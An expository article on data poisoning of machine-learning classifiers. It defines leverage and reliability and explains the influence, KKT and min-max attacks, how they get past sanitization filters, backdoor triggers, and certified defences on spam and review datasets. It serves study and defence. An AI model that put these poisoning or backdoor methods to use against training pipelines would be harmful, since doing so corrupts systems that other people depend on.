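# Targeted and Indiscriminate Data Poisoning of Deep Networks: Leverage and Reliability

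## Data poisoning, its goals and the meaning of leverage

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds corrupted examples to a model's training data, or alters examples already there, so that the trained model makes errors. The attacker needs access only to the data, not to the model, and many developers take their data from places where anyone can contribute. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes neural networks whose builders collect training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters came soon after, and attacks on image classifiers later.

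These attacks differ widely in how much error they cause for each corrupted example. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked spam filters and other simple classifiers. On the most vulnerable of these, the error rate rose by several percentage points for every 1% of poison. They remarked that attacks aimed at particular test examples avoid the difficulties that neural networks pose, but "at the cost of lower leverage". Testing that remark requires a definition of leverage, and first an account of how training works and where the attacker intervenes.

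### Training and the poisoned training set

A classifier takes an input x, such as the word counts of an email, and returns a label y, such as spam or legitimate. Its behaviour depends on a list of numbers, the parameters θ, and training means choosing them. The trainer picks a loss function ℓ(θ; x, y), which is large when a model with parameters θ does badly on the example (x, y), and looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss on the training set D:

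$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D), \qquad L(\theta; D) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The regularization term, which contains λ, discourages large parameters. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that low loss on the training set is a guide to low loss on later data only if both come from the same distribution, and that an attacker who controls some of the training data breaks this condition.

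Trainers minimize a continuous surrogate loss instead of the number of mistakes, because that number changes in jumps as θ changes and gives an optimizer no slope to follow. Support vector machines, the linear classifiers in most of Koh and colleagues' experiments, use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero for an example that the model gets right with yθᵀx ≥ 1. It is 4 for a misclassified example with yθᵀx = −3, and 31 for one with yθᵀx = −30. One misclassified example can therefore add an unlimited amount to the hinge loss, though it adds only one to the number of mistakes.

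The victim, meaning whoever trains the model, has a set D_c of n clean training points. The attacker adds a set D_p of εn poisoned points, and the victim trains on the union. The poisoning fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. When ε is small, it is close to the poisoned share of the whole training set (three poisoned points per hundred clean ones are 2.9% of the total), but the gap grows with ε, and a training set that is half poison has an ε of 100%.

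The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the number of points he controls. In the threat model of Koh and colleagues, he knows the clean training data, the victim's training procedure and even the test set, while the victim sees only the mixture of clean and poisoned data and may discard points that look anomalous before training. In their experiments, the attacker adds at most 3%, and the victim's filter removes 5% of each class. They assume a fully informed attacker because a defence that withstands him will also withstand a less informed one. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call this the white-box setting in their survey of the field, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. In the black-box attacks that they found most common in poisoning, the attacker trains a stand-in model on similar data, designs the points against it, and relies on them also working against the real victim. They also distinguish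 victims who train from scratch, starting with random parameters, from those who fine-tune, adjusting all or only the last part of a network that somebody else has trained, using new data.

The attacker's task is then the following optimization:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(\hat{\theta}; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \varepsilon |D_c|, \quad \hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

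This is a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the solution of another one. The attacker chooses poisoned points to make the test loss high (the outer level), and the victim trains a model to make the training loss low (the inner level). The poisoned points affect the test loss only through the victim's trained parameters θ̂, so to evaluate a candidate set, the attacker has to work out what model the victim would train on it.

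A toy case illustrates both levels. Suppose the victim estimates a single number θ by minimizing the average squared distance to the data, and the clean data have mean 0. If the attacker puts all εn points at position a, the solution to the inner problem is θ̂ = εa/(1 + ε). The attacker then solves the outer problem by making a as large as possible. If ε is 3% and a can be at most 10, the estimate moves to 0.29. Without a limit on a, the attacker could move the estimate arbitrarily far, so Koh and colleagues confine the poisoned points to a feasible set, the region of points that pass the victim's filter.

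No such formula exists for real classifiers. Bilevel problems are generally intractable to solve exactly, even when the inner problem alone is easy, so every practical attack uses approximations. The formula above already contains one, because it measures damage by surrogate loss, while the attacker cares about errors. Goldblum and colleagues observe that the early attacks on classical models had to solve the inner problem exactly. This is infeasible for neural networks, so attackers have had to simulate a few steps of training or use heuristics.

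### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

In the bilevel problem, the attacker chooses what D_test contains, and the main kinds of poisoning differ in that choice. A spam filter can illustrate all of them. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. In the paper's scenario, an organization periodically retrains the filter on the mail it receives, so anyone can contribute training data by sending the organization mail.

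An **indiscriminate attack** aims to raise the average error on ordinary test data. Against a spam filter, the attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary of everyday words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam, and legitimate mail disappears from the inbox until users give up on the filter. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, 101 such messages against 10,000 ordinary ones were enough to make the filter useless. They cautioned that the message count understates the size of the attack because the messages were so long. About 200 of them, or 2% by number, contained more than six times as many words as the entire original training set.

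A **targeted attack** aims at one chosen test point, the target, or at a small chosen group. Suppose a contractor wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. He sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the competitor and its products. After training on this spam, the filter blocks the bid, while other mail arrives as before. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who guessed only 30% of each target's words still changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

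A **backdoor attack** makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. If a spammer got messages containing an odd phrase into the training mail, labelled as legitimate, he could later get any spam delivered by adding that phrase. He does not need to have a particular message in mind when he poisons the data, but he must be able to insert the trigger later. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a borderline case in which a rival floods a customer with spam that mentions a company's name, until the filter discards all of that company's promotions. The name works as a trigger, but the innocent company inserts it rather than the attacker.

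Sources name and group these attacks differently. NIST calls indiscriminate attacks "availability attacks", because their aim is to make the system unusable, and classes targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations. Koh and colleagues treat a backdoor as a form of targeted attack, while NIST and Cinà and colleagues list it separately. The separate listing suits a discussion of damage better, because a backdoor can affect any number of inputs and a single-target attack affects one. Barreno and colleagues, who first distinguished targeted from indiscriminate attacks, describe the distinction as a spectrum. Many attacks fall in between, such as poisoning a fake-news detector to accept everything from a certain website.

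An attacker who can choose labels can easily mount a targeted attack by inserting several mislabeled examples similar to the target, from which the model learns the wrong label. For this reason, according to NIST, researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where the poisoned points must have labels that look correct to a human.

### Convex and non-convex losses

How well an attacker can predict the outcome of training depends on the shape of the training loss as a function of the model's parameters. The loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface, as in a bowl. Moving downhill from any starting point then leads to the same lowest loss, and with the regularization term added, only one choice of parameters reaches it. Linear classifiers with the hinge loss have this property, so the attacker can compute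 the victim's parameters without knowing where the victim's optimizer will start.

A neural network passes its input through several layers, and parameters in one layer multiply the effects of parameters in another. As a result, the training loss forms a landscape with many valleys. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes small downhill steps on randomly ordered batches of data. The random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator, determines both the starting parameters and the order of the batches. A different seed can lead to a different valley on the same data, and two networks with the same overall accuracy may still disagree about a particular image. An attacker who has calculated the lowest point of the landscape therefore still can't tell where training will stop.

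### Leverage and reliability

Koh and colleagues write of "high-leverage" attacks without giving a formula. What they have in mind is clear enough from the puzzle that they use to explain their interest in indiscriminate attacks: how could someone who controls 1% of the data add 10% to the test error? A ratio captures this. It is a working measure for comparing attacks, and not a definition of theirs:

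$$\text{leverage} = \frac{\text{rise in average test error, in percentage points}}{\text{poisoning fraction } \varepsilon, \text{ in per cent}}$$

The attacker in their puzzle has a leverage of about 10.

Leverage has a different meaning in statistics. In linear regression, the leverage of a data point is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x is the point's input and X is the table of all inputs. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the fitted value at that point responds to the point's own label. It depends only on the inputs, so a remote point has high leverage even when its label agrees perfectly with the trend and removing the point would not change the fit. In data poisoning, leverage measures the harm that a whole set of poisoned points has done to a particular victim on a particular test set.

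A leverage of 1 is a natural dividing line, for a reason Koh and colleagues touch on when they discuss defences. Suppose the victim could minimize the number of mistakes directly, and the best parameters for the n clean training points make k mistakes on them. After εn poisoned points are added, the same parameters make at most k + εn mistakes. The victim picks the parameters with the fewest mistakes on the mixture, so the chosen model also makes at most k + εn mistakes, and no more than that on the clean points alone. Poisoning therefore raises the error rate on the clean training data by at most ε, which is a leverage of at most 1. Leverage above 1 must come from a surrogate loss on which one mistake can weigh as much as many, from imperfect optimization, or from a gap between training and test data.

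The Enron spam dataset contains 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails. Koh and colleagues added poisoned emails equal to 3% of the training set, computed to pull the minimum of the training loss towards bad parameters. The test error of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24%, a leverage of (24 − 3)/3 = 7. Some 124 poisoned emails thus caused about 217 additional errors on unmodified test emails, or 1.75 errors per poisoned email.

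An attack's leverage varies with the amount of poison and the dataset. One of their attacks raised the Enron error to 13% with 1% poison and to 21% with 3%, so its leverage fell from 10 to 6. The same attack hardly affected a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Comparisons of leverage are therefore meaningful only at similar values of ε, and they reflect the data as much as the attack.

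For the other case, suppose an attacker adds 50 images to a training set of 50,000. The attacker places them near one image in a test set of 10,000, so that the trained network gets that image wrong and no other prediction changes. The number 50 comes from Koh and colleagues, who cite an attack by Shafahi and colleagues; the data set sizes are round figures for illustration. The poisoning fraction is 0.1%, and the one extra error raises the test error by 0.01 percentage points. The leverage is therefore 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, compared with 7 for Enron. With a leverage of 7, the same 50 images would have caused 70 errors.

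Average error is a poor measure of a targeted attacker's success, because it gives every test image the same weight and he does not. Barreno and colleagues describe the difference in terms of costs. A targeted attack concentrates a high cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate one spreads it over many. If blocking a single bid wins a contract, further errors are worth nothing to the attacker, and they may even hurt him by making the attack easier to detect. NIST notes that the victim can usually detect an availability attack from ordinary performance figures because they drop so far, whereas one wrong prediction in 10,000 barely changes them.

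For a single target, the ratio also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test images instead of 10,000, the same poison and the same single error would have given a leverage of 1 instead of 0.1. If D_test contains only the target, as it would in the attacker's own version of the bilevel problem, the error goes from 0 to 100% and the leverage is 1,000. The value 0.1 is therefore the right measure only of how much general damage the attacker does with his points, which is largely what the debate about neural networks is about.

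Reliability is the share of fresh training runs in which the same poisoned points achieve the attacker's goal, which leverage does not measure. If the victim trains ten networks on the same poisoned data with ten different seeds, and six misclassify the target, the reliability is 60%. For an indiscriminate attack, measuring reliability requires a definition of success, such as a rise in test error of at least five percentage points. When the loss is strictly convex and the victim minimizes it exactly, every run ends at the same parameters, so reliability is either 0% or 100%. Published success rates often measure something different. The 90% reported by Nelson and colleagues is a share of target emails, each with its own attack. A method that succeeds on 90% of targets might do so on every retraining, or its success might depend heavily on the seed.

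### The 2018 claim and its premises

Koh and colleagues made their remark about leverage in a paragraph on the limits of their own work. All of their attacks assume that attacker and victim can both find the parameters that globally minimize the training loss. That is reasonable for a linear classifier and doubtful for a neural network. The paragraph is short, and it packs together several claims that can be true or false independently:

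1. Strong indiscriminate attacks work by moving the global minimum of the training loss.
2. Training a neural network may not reach that minimum, and what it does reach can change with the random seed.
3. Poisoned points that resemble the target but have a different label avoid this difficulty.
4. They avoid it at lower leverage.

The three strong attacks in the paper move the global minimum by construction, but other indiscriminate attacks might work differently. Poison could also act on the path that training takes. Koh and colleagues note that a single poisoned point might leave a network stuck at a very bad local minimum, which would help the attacker. They also mention that an attack might fail under a new random seed, which would hurt him. They give both as examples of why non-convex models are hard to analyse, but neither is an experimental result, since the paper's experiments cover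 only linear classifiers.

The claim about resemblance makes intuitive sense because a network that fits its training data will tend to give the same label to inputs it represents similarly, whichever minimum it has reached. An attacker who surrounds the target with wrongly labelled neighbours therefore need not predict the exact parameters. But the four attacks that the paragraph cites rely on different kinds of resemblance. Two are backdoors, in which the poisoned points and the later test inputs share a trigger and may otherwise look nothing alike. The other two aim at individual inputs, and in the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the poisoned points resemble the target in the network's internal representation but not to the eye. If the victim's training changes that representation, the resemblance may be lost. The reliability of such attacks across seeds therefore has to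 be measured.

Lower leverage can mean simply that the attacker wanted one error and got it, which almost by definition raises the average error very little. It can also mean that the method is limited, because points that work by resemblance influence only their own surroundings and could not do more even if the attacker wanted them to. The difference shows when an attacker tries to cause many errors. If each error takes 50 poisoned images and these numbers simply add, then 1,000 errors on the 10,000 test images, a rise of ten percentage points, require 50,000 poisoned images, as many as there are clean ones. Leverage stays at 0.1 however many the attacker adds. To reach the Enron figure of 7 on data sets of this size, each poisoned image would have to cause 1.4 errors instead of a fiftieth of one. The method could approach that figure only if neighbouring targets can share poisoned images,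 and the 2018 paper has no evidence on whether they can.

Koh and colleagues raised two open questions. The first is whether attacks like theirs, which change the global minimizer, remain effective on non-convex models. If they do, network training follows the minimum closely enough for the attacker's calculation to carry over, even if no run reaches it exactly. The second is whether the methods of targeted attacks can be used to design high-leverage indiscriminate attacks on such models, so that an attack tolerates unpredictable training without being confined to one target. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later took a third approach. They optimized the poison against neural networks directly and generated tens of thousands of poisoned points at once, where most earlier methods had produced them one by one.

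## How attacks on convex models gain leverage

Koh and colleagues reached a leverage of about 7 against linear classifiers, whose training loss is convex. Whether an attacker could reach similar leverage against a neural network depends on where the extra errors come from and which steps of the attacker's calculation need convexity.

### The cap on mistakes and how a surrogate loss removes it

The cap of 1 on leverage on the clean training data holds for a victim who minimizes the number of mistakes. In symbols, the argument takes three lines, and only the last one fails for real classifiers. Let E(θ; D) be the share of points in D that a model with parameters θ gets wrong. Let θ* be the parameters with the fewest mistakes on the clean points D_c, and θ̂ those with the fewest on the clean and poisoned points together. Then

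$$\begin{aligned} E(\hat\theta; D_c) &\le E(\hat\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon\, E(\hat\theta; D_p) \\ &\le E(\theta^*; D_c) + \varepsilon\, E(\theta^*; D_p) \\ &\le E(\theta^*; D_c) + \varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because an error rate cannot be negative, the second because θ̂ is the best choice for the mixture, and the third because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Koh and colleagues give the cap as ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the whole training set. If 3% of training points are poisoned, the clean training error rises by at most 3.1 percentage points.

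The cap does not apply to test error, because the argument only covers points the victim trained on. The Enron classifier has more features (5,116 distinct words) than training emails, so many sets of weights may classify every training email correctly and still disagree about new ones. An attacker could then use a few poisoned points to rule out the sets that classify new emails well, which would raise test error by more than ε without causing any extra mistakes on the clean training emails.

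Finding the parameters with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard, and Koh and colleagues cite results showing that even an approximate solution can be hard to find. Real victims therefore minimize a surrogate loss, and so lose even the protection on the training data. The first two lines of the argument still hold with the average loss in place of the error rate. In the third line, however, the 1 becomes the largest loss a poisoned point can have, which is unbounded for common surrogates.

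A model with a single weight w is enough to see the effect. It predicts the sign of wx, and the victim trains it with the squared loss (wx − y)². The clean data are 50 points at x = 1 with label +1 and 50 points at x = −1 with label −1. The best weight is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 100/100 = 1, and it fits every point perfectly. Now the attacker adds three points at x = 40 with label −1:

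$$w = \frac{100 - 3\cdot 40}{100 + 3\cdot 40^2} = \frac{-20}{4900} \approx -0.004$$

The weight is tiny, but its sign is wrong, so the model misclassifies all 100 clean points. Three per cent of poison has raised the error by 100 percentage points, a leverage of 33. A victim that minimized the number of training mistakes would have kept a positive weight and made three mistakes instead of 100.

The trainer ends up with the worse classifier because its total loss is lower. At w = 1, the model fits the 100 clean points perfectly but predicts 40 instead of −1 for each of the three poisoned points, which gives a loss of 41² = 1,681 per poisoned point and 5,043 in total. At w = −0.004, the total loss over all 103 points is only about 103, nearly all of it from the clean points.

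If the poisoned points lie at distance a, the numerator is n(1 − εa), so the weight changes sign only if εa exceeds 1. The hinge loss has the same threshold. With 3% poison, the points must lie more than 33 times as far out as the clean ones. If the victim accepts only points between −10 and 10, three poisoned points can lower the weight only to 70/400 = 0.175, which causes no errors. To flip the sign, the attacker would need more than ten poisoned points for every hundred clean ones. Limits on where points may lie therefore matter as much as limits on their number.

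Some of these limits come from the data. A pixel has a value between 0 and 1, and a word count is a non-negative whole number. Others come from the victim's filter, and Koh and colleagues designed their poisoned points to pass several common filters.

An experiment with mislabeled emails confirms that the position of poison points matters. Koh and colleagues let the attacker copy emails from the Enron test set and reverse their labels, but not change their contents. With 3% poison, the test error rose by only about two percentage points, a leverage of 0.7, even though the victim used just one simple filter. Attacks that also controlled the contents raised the error by 15 to 20 points. The one-weight model explains why copying is weaker, since a mislabeled copy of a clean point lies at distance 1 and can therefore cancel only one clean point.

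### The influence attack

When a model has thousands of weights instead of one, good positions for the poisoned points are no longer obvious. Koh and colleagues developed three methods for finding them, each of which replaces the bilevel problem with an easier one.

In the **influence attack**, the attacker starts with mislabeled training points and moves them step by step in the direction that increases the test loss. This requires the derivative of the test loss with respect to a poisoned point's position x̃, which depends on how the trained parameters θ̂ change when x̃ shifts slightly. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates this change without retraining the model.

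The estimate follows from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum. If x̃ shifts slightly, the gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero, and the parameters must move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the training loss, which the matrix of its second derivatives, the Hessian H, describes. In a steep bowl the minimum moves only a little, and in a shallow one it moves further. Leaving out a constant factor, which affects only the size of the steps, the result is

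$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \tilde x} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial \tilde x} = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

where g_test is the average gradient of the loss on the test set. After each step, the attacker moves any point that has left the feasible set back to the nearest permitted position, retrains the model and computes the derivative again.

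Convexity matters here because the formula uses the inverse Hessian. With a convex loss and some regularization, the inverse always exists and there is only one minimum, so retraining leads to the minimum whose movement the formula predicts. A neural network retrained with a new random seed can reach a different minimum, which the formula cannot account for.

The attack is difficult to optimize even against linear classifiers. The test loss is not a convex function of the positions of the poisoned points, so the attacker can get stuck at a poor local optimum. The hinge loss also consists of straight pieces with no curvature, which makes the derivative unreliable for deciding where to move the points. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the hinge loss with a smooth approximation when they computed the attack.

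They also found a way to reduce computation. Poisoned points affect the trained parameters only through the sum of their gradients, because with a strictly convex loss, any set of points with the same gradient sum produces the same minimum. For support vector machines and logistic regression, they proved that copies of two distinct points, one in each class, can replace any set of poisoned points without increasing the total number, provided the permitted inputs in each class form a convex set. On Enron, the attacker therefore optimizes two positions instead of 124. A support vector machine with k classes needs at most k(k − 1) distinct points.

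### The KKT attack and decoy parameters

The influence attack is slow because the victim's parameters change whenever a poisoned point moves. In the **KKT attack**, the attacker fixes the parameters first. He picks decoy parameters, which have a high test error and which he wants the victim to learn, and then looks for poisoned points that make them the minimum of the training loss. The name refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of an optimization problem through gradients. Without the regularization term, the condition is

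$$\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x,y) \;+\; \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};\tilde x,\tilde y) \;=\; 0$$

Once the attacker has chosen the decoy, the first sum is a fixed vector that the poisoned points have to cancel. In the one-weight model with the decoy w = −20/4900, the gradients of the 100 clean points add up to −200.8 and each poisoned point contributes 66.9, so three poisoned points cancel the clean gradient exactly, each offsetting about 33 clean points. If exact cancellation is impossible, the attacker makes the remaining gradient as small as possible.

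For a convex loss, a zero gradient at the decoy parameters guarantees that they are a global minimum. Regularization makes that minimum unique, so an exact optimizer must reach it. For a neural network, a zero gradient shows only that the loss surface is flat at that point, which could be a saddle or a minimum that training never reaches. Researchers have still since used the same gradient cancellation to attack neural networks.

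The attack is fast because of the form of the hinge loss as well as its convexity. A point that contributes to the hinge loss has gradient −yx, so its pull on the model is proportional to its distance from the origin. The cancellation condition is then linear in the positions of the poisoned points. For a given split of the poison between the two classes, finding these positions is therefore a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. The attacker tries several splits and keeps the best one.

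A decoy should have a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data, or a few poisoned points will not be enough to make it the minimum. Koh and colleagues obtained candidates by training models on the clean data together with repeated copies of mislabeled test points. These models learn some wrong answers while still fitting the clean data fairly well. They computed an attack for each of 48 candidates on Enron and kept the most damaging. Attacks that aimed at a decoy with very high test error and failed to reach it sometimes did more damage than attacks that exactly reached a less harmful one.

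For logistic regression, an attacker does not have to choose a decoy in advance. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses the zero-gradient condition to rewrite the bilevel problem exactly as a single-level problem, so a solver can look for the parameters and the poisoned points together. The new problem is still not convex, but its only non-convex constraints are equations containing products of two variables. Attacks found by local optimization made predictions worse on most of the eight datasets tested.

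### The min-max attack

The **min-max attack** avoids the two-level structure by replacing the test loss with the training loss. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) introduced it in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. If the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data and the model does not overfit, its loss is about the same on both. Losses are never negative, so the clean training loss is at most the clean loss plus ε times the average loss on the poisoned points. The attacker maximizes this sum, which is the quantity that the victim minimizes:

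$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\min_\theta \big[L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon L(\theta;D_p)\big] \;\le\; \min_\theta \Big[L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

Here F is the feasible set, and L is the average loss without regularization. The two players move in the opposite order on the right-hand side. For any fixed model, the worst poison is the permitted point with the highest loss, repeated εn times. The attacker can therefore repeatedly find that point for the current model, add it to the poison, and take one training step. Steinhardt and colleagues did this on a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, and almost all the points they found were close to a single position on the boundary of the feasible set, as one would expect from the one-weight model.

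The inequality holds for any loss. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that for a convex loss, the gap between the inequality's two sides shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows. The points from the alternating procedure then come close to the highest combined loss that any attack could cause. Without convexity, the procedure may still produce useful poison, but there is no such guarantee.

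A high combined loss does not always mean a high test loss, because the loss may come from the poisoned points. In the one-weight model with points limited to distance 10, training with the hinge loss leaves the weight at 1. The three poisoned points raise the combined loss to 0.33, but the loss on the clean points stays at zero. Koh and colleagues addressed this by using only poisoned points that have a low loss under a set of decoy parameters. These points have a high loss under the current model, so fitting them pulls the model towards the decoy.

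Replacing the test loss with the training loss also limits the attack to indiscriminate poisoning, because it works only if the attacker wants errors on data that resemble the training set. The influence and KKT attacks can use any test set, including one that contains a single target.

### Results on spam and film reviews

Koh and colleagues ran these attacks on Enron and on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative. They tried five filters and reported the error under the one that protected the victim best. The table gives these test errors with 3% poison and the leverage calculated from them.

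| Attack | Enron test error (clean: 2.9%) | Leverage | Time to reach 17% on Enron | IMDB test error (clean: 11.9%) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 5.1 | 286 minutes | too slow to run | – |
| KKT | 22.5% | 6.5 | 27 seconds | 27.8% | 5.3 |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 6.9 | 28 minutes | 29.2% | 5.8 |

The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The final errors differed much less than the running times. The influence attack reached an error of about 21% when the attacker updated the feasible set as the poisoned points moved. High leverage on these datasets therefore does not depend on a particular approximation. Leverage was lower in a test with ten classes, where the min-max attack raised the error on handwritten digits from 7.5% to 13.7%, a leverage of about 2.

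Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can make poisoning more damaging, even though it limits how much any single point can change the model. They designed the poison for a regularization strength λ of 0.09 and then trained Enron classifiers with values from 0.009 to 0.9. When the victim filtered points by their distance from the centre of their class, the test error generally rose with λ. At the weakest setting, the influence attack produced an error below 10%, although the min-max attack still produced 22%. Their explanation is that a strongly regularized model cannot fit both the clean data and the few poisoned points, so it fits the clean data less well. In the one-weight model, regularization adds a constant to the denominator, which makes the weight smaller but does not correct its sign.

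This finding also helps identify the source of the leverage. Koh and colleagues conclude that the Enron attacks do not rely on overfitting, because stronger regularization should then have weakened them. The evidence comes from a single dataset, but it fits the one-weight model, in which the damage comes entirely from the surrogate loss.

The attacks also worked when some of the attacker's assumptions were wrong. Koh and colleagues tested one victim who made only one pass through the data, and so stopped short of the exact minimum, and another who used the logistic loss when the attacker had planned for the hinge loss. The poison stayed effective in both cases, unless the victim discarded high-loss points, which greatly reduced the damage. This is plausible for a convex loss, because an optimizer that stops early is still moving toward the minimum the attacker chose.

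### Why some datasets are easier to poison

The same methods barely affect some other datasets. The attacks may have been too weak there, or it may be that no attack could have done much better. A failed attack is consistent with both explanations, but an upper bound on the damage from every possible attack can distinguish them.

Steinhardt and colleagues derived such a bound from the right-hand side of the min-max formula. For any parameters θ,

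$$L(\hat\theta;D_c)\;\le\; L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

If the victim kept θ, the poison would add at most ε times the largest permitted loss. Training finds parameters at least as good as θ on the combined data, so the clean loss cannot exceed this amount. This is the same argument as for the cap, with the largest permitted loss in place of 1. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average hinge loss also limits the error rate.

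If the victim in the one-weight model accepts points up to distance 10, then with w = 1 and 3% poison the bound is 0 + 0.03 × 11 = 0.33, so no attack can make the model misclassify more than 33% of the clean points. The true worst case is no errors, so the bound can be very loose. If the victim accepts points up to distance 40, the bound exceeds 1 for every w and therefore gives no guarantee.

The bound applies to a victim who reaches the global minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that it is no longer guaranteed when the loss is non-convex, because the victim may end up in a bad local minimum. Even in the convex case, the bound on test error is only approximate. It assumes that training and test losses are close and that the victim's filter does not remove important clean points.

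Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to MNIST-1-7, a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish photographs. They assumed a filter that uses the true centre of each class. With 30% poison, they certified that the test error could not exceed 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack they tried raised it above 4%. Without poison, both classifiers have an error of about 1%, so the certified leverage is at most about 0.2 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.3 on Dogfish. When the victim instead estimated the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%. With 5% poison or less, both datasets remained safe.

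IMDB gave the opposite result. In the 2017 experiments, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%, although the filter knew the true centres there too. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the size of the vocabulary. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Each of these irrelevant words gives the attacker another direction in which to move the poisoned points, but does not move the two classes further apart. A year later, the improved min-max attack raised the error to 29%. Known attacks therefore give only a lower limit on a dataset's vulnerability, and for the text datasets this was far below the certified upper limit. Researchers are still working on tighter guarantees, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to provide exact ones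 for standard training procedures.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for the properties that distinguish these datasets. They ran the three attacks and a fourth against support vector machines without any filter. On most datasets the attacks did similar damage, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

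To explain the variation, Suya and colleagues projected every point onto the direction that the clean classifier uses to separate the classes. Along this direction they measured the distance between the class averages (the separation), the standard deviation within the classes (the spread), and the length of the interval that permitted points can cover (the permitted range). The table lists the largest increase in error that they achieved with 3% poison and two ratios of these three measurements. MNIST 6–9 and 4–9 are two more pairs of handwritten digits, and Adult contains census records. For "Enron, filtered", they removed the 3% of emails nearest to the clean classifier's boundary.

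| Dataset | Clean error | Increase, percentage points | Leverage | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.9 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 2.2 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 2.6 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 10.6 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
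| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 11.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are far lower for Enron than for the other datasets. The one-weight model suggests a threshold for the last column. Its class averages are 2 apart, and if points may lie anywhere between −a and a, the permitted range is 2a. The sign flips when εa > 1, which is the same as the separation divided by the permitted range being smaller than ε. With 3% poison, only the two Enron datasets are below that threshold, and they are the only ones with an increase of more than eight percentage points. Real data have spread and many dimensions, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

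Suya and colleagues prove a more exact version for data on a line. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with averages γ₁ and γ₂ and the same spread σ, and the attacker may place points between −u and u. The classifier can choose only a threshold and which side of it to call positive. The strongest attack puts all of its points at the two ends of the interval, with labels that contradict the clean data. If these points make the classifier swap its two sides, the error becomes Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is one minus the clean error, so a classifier that had a 2% error rate would have a 98% error rate. If the sides do not swap, the attacker can only shift the threshold. A larger interval makes a swap easier. Classes that are far apart relative to their spread make a swap harder and leave fewer clean points near the threshold for a shift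 to affect.

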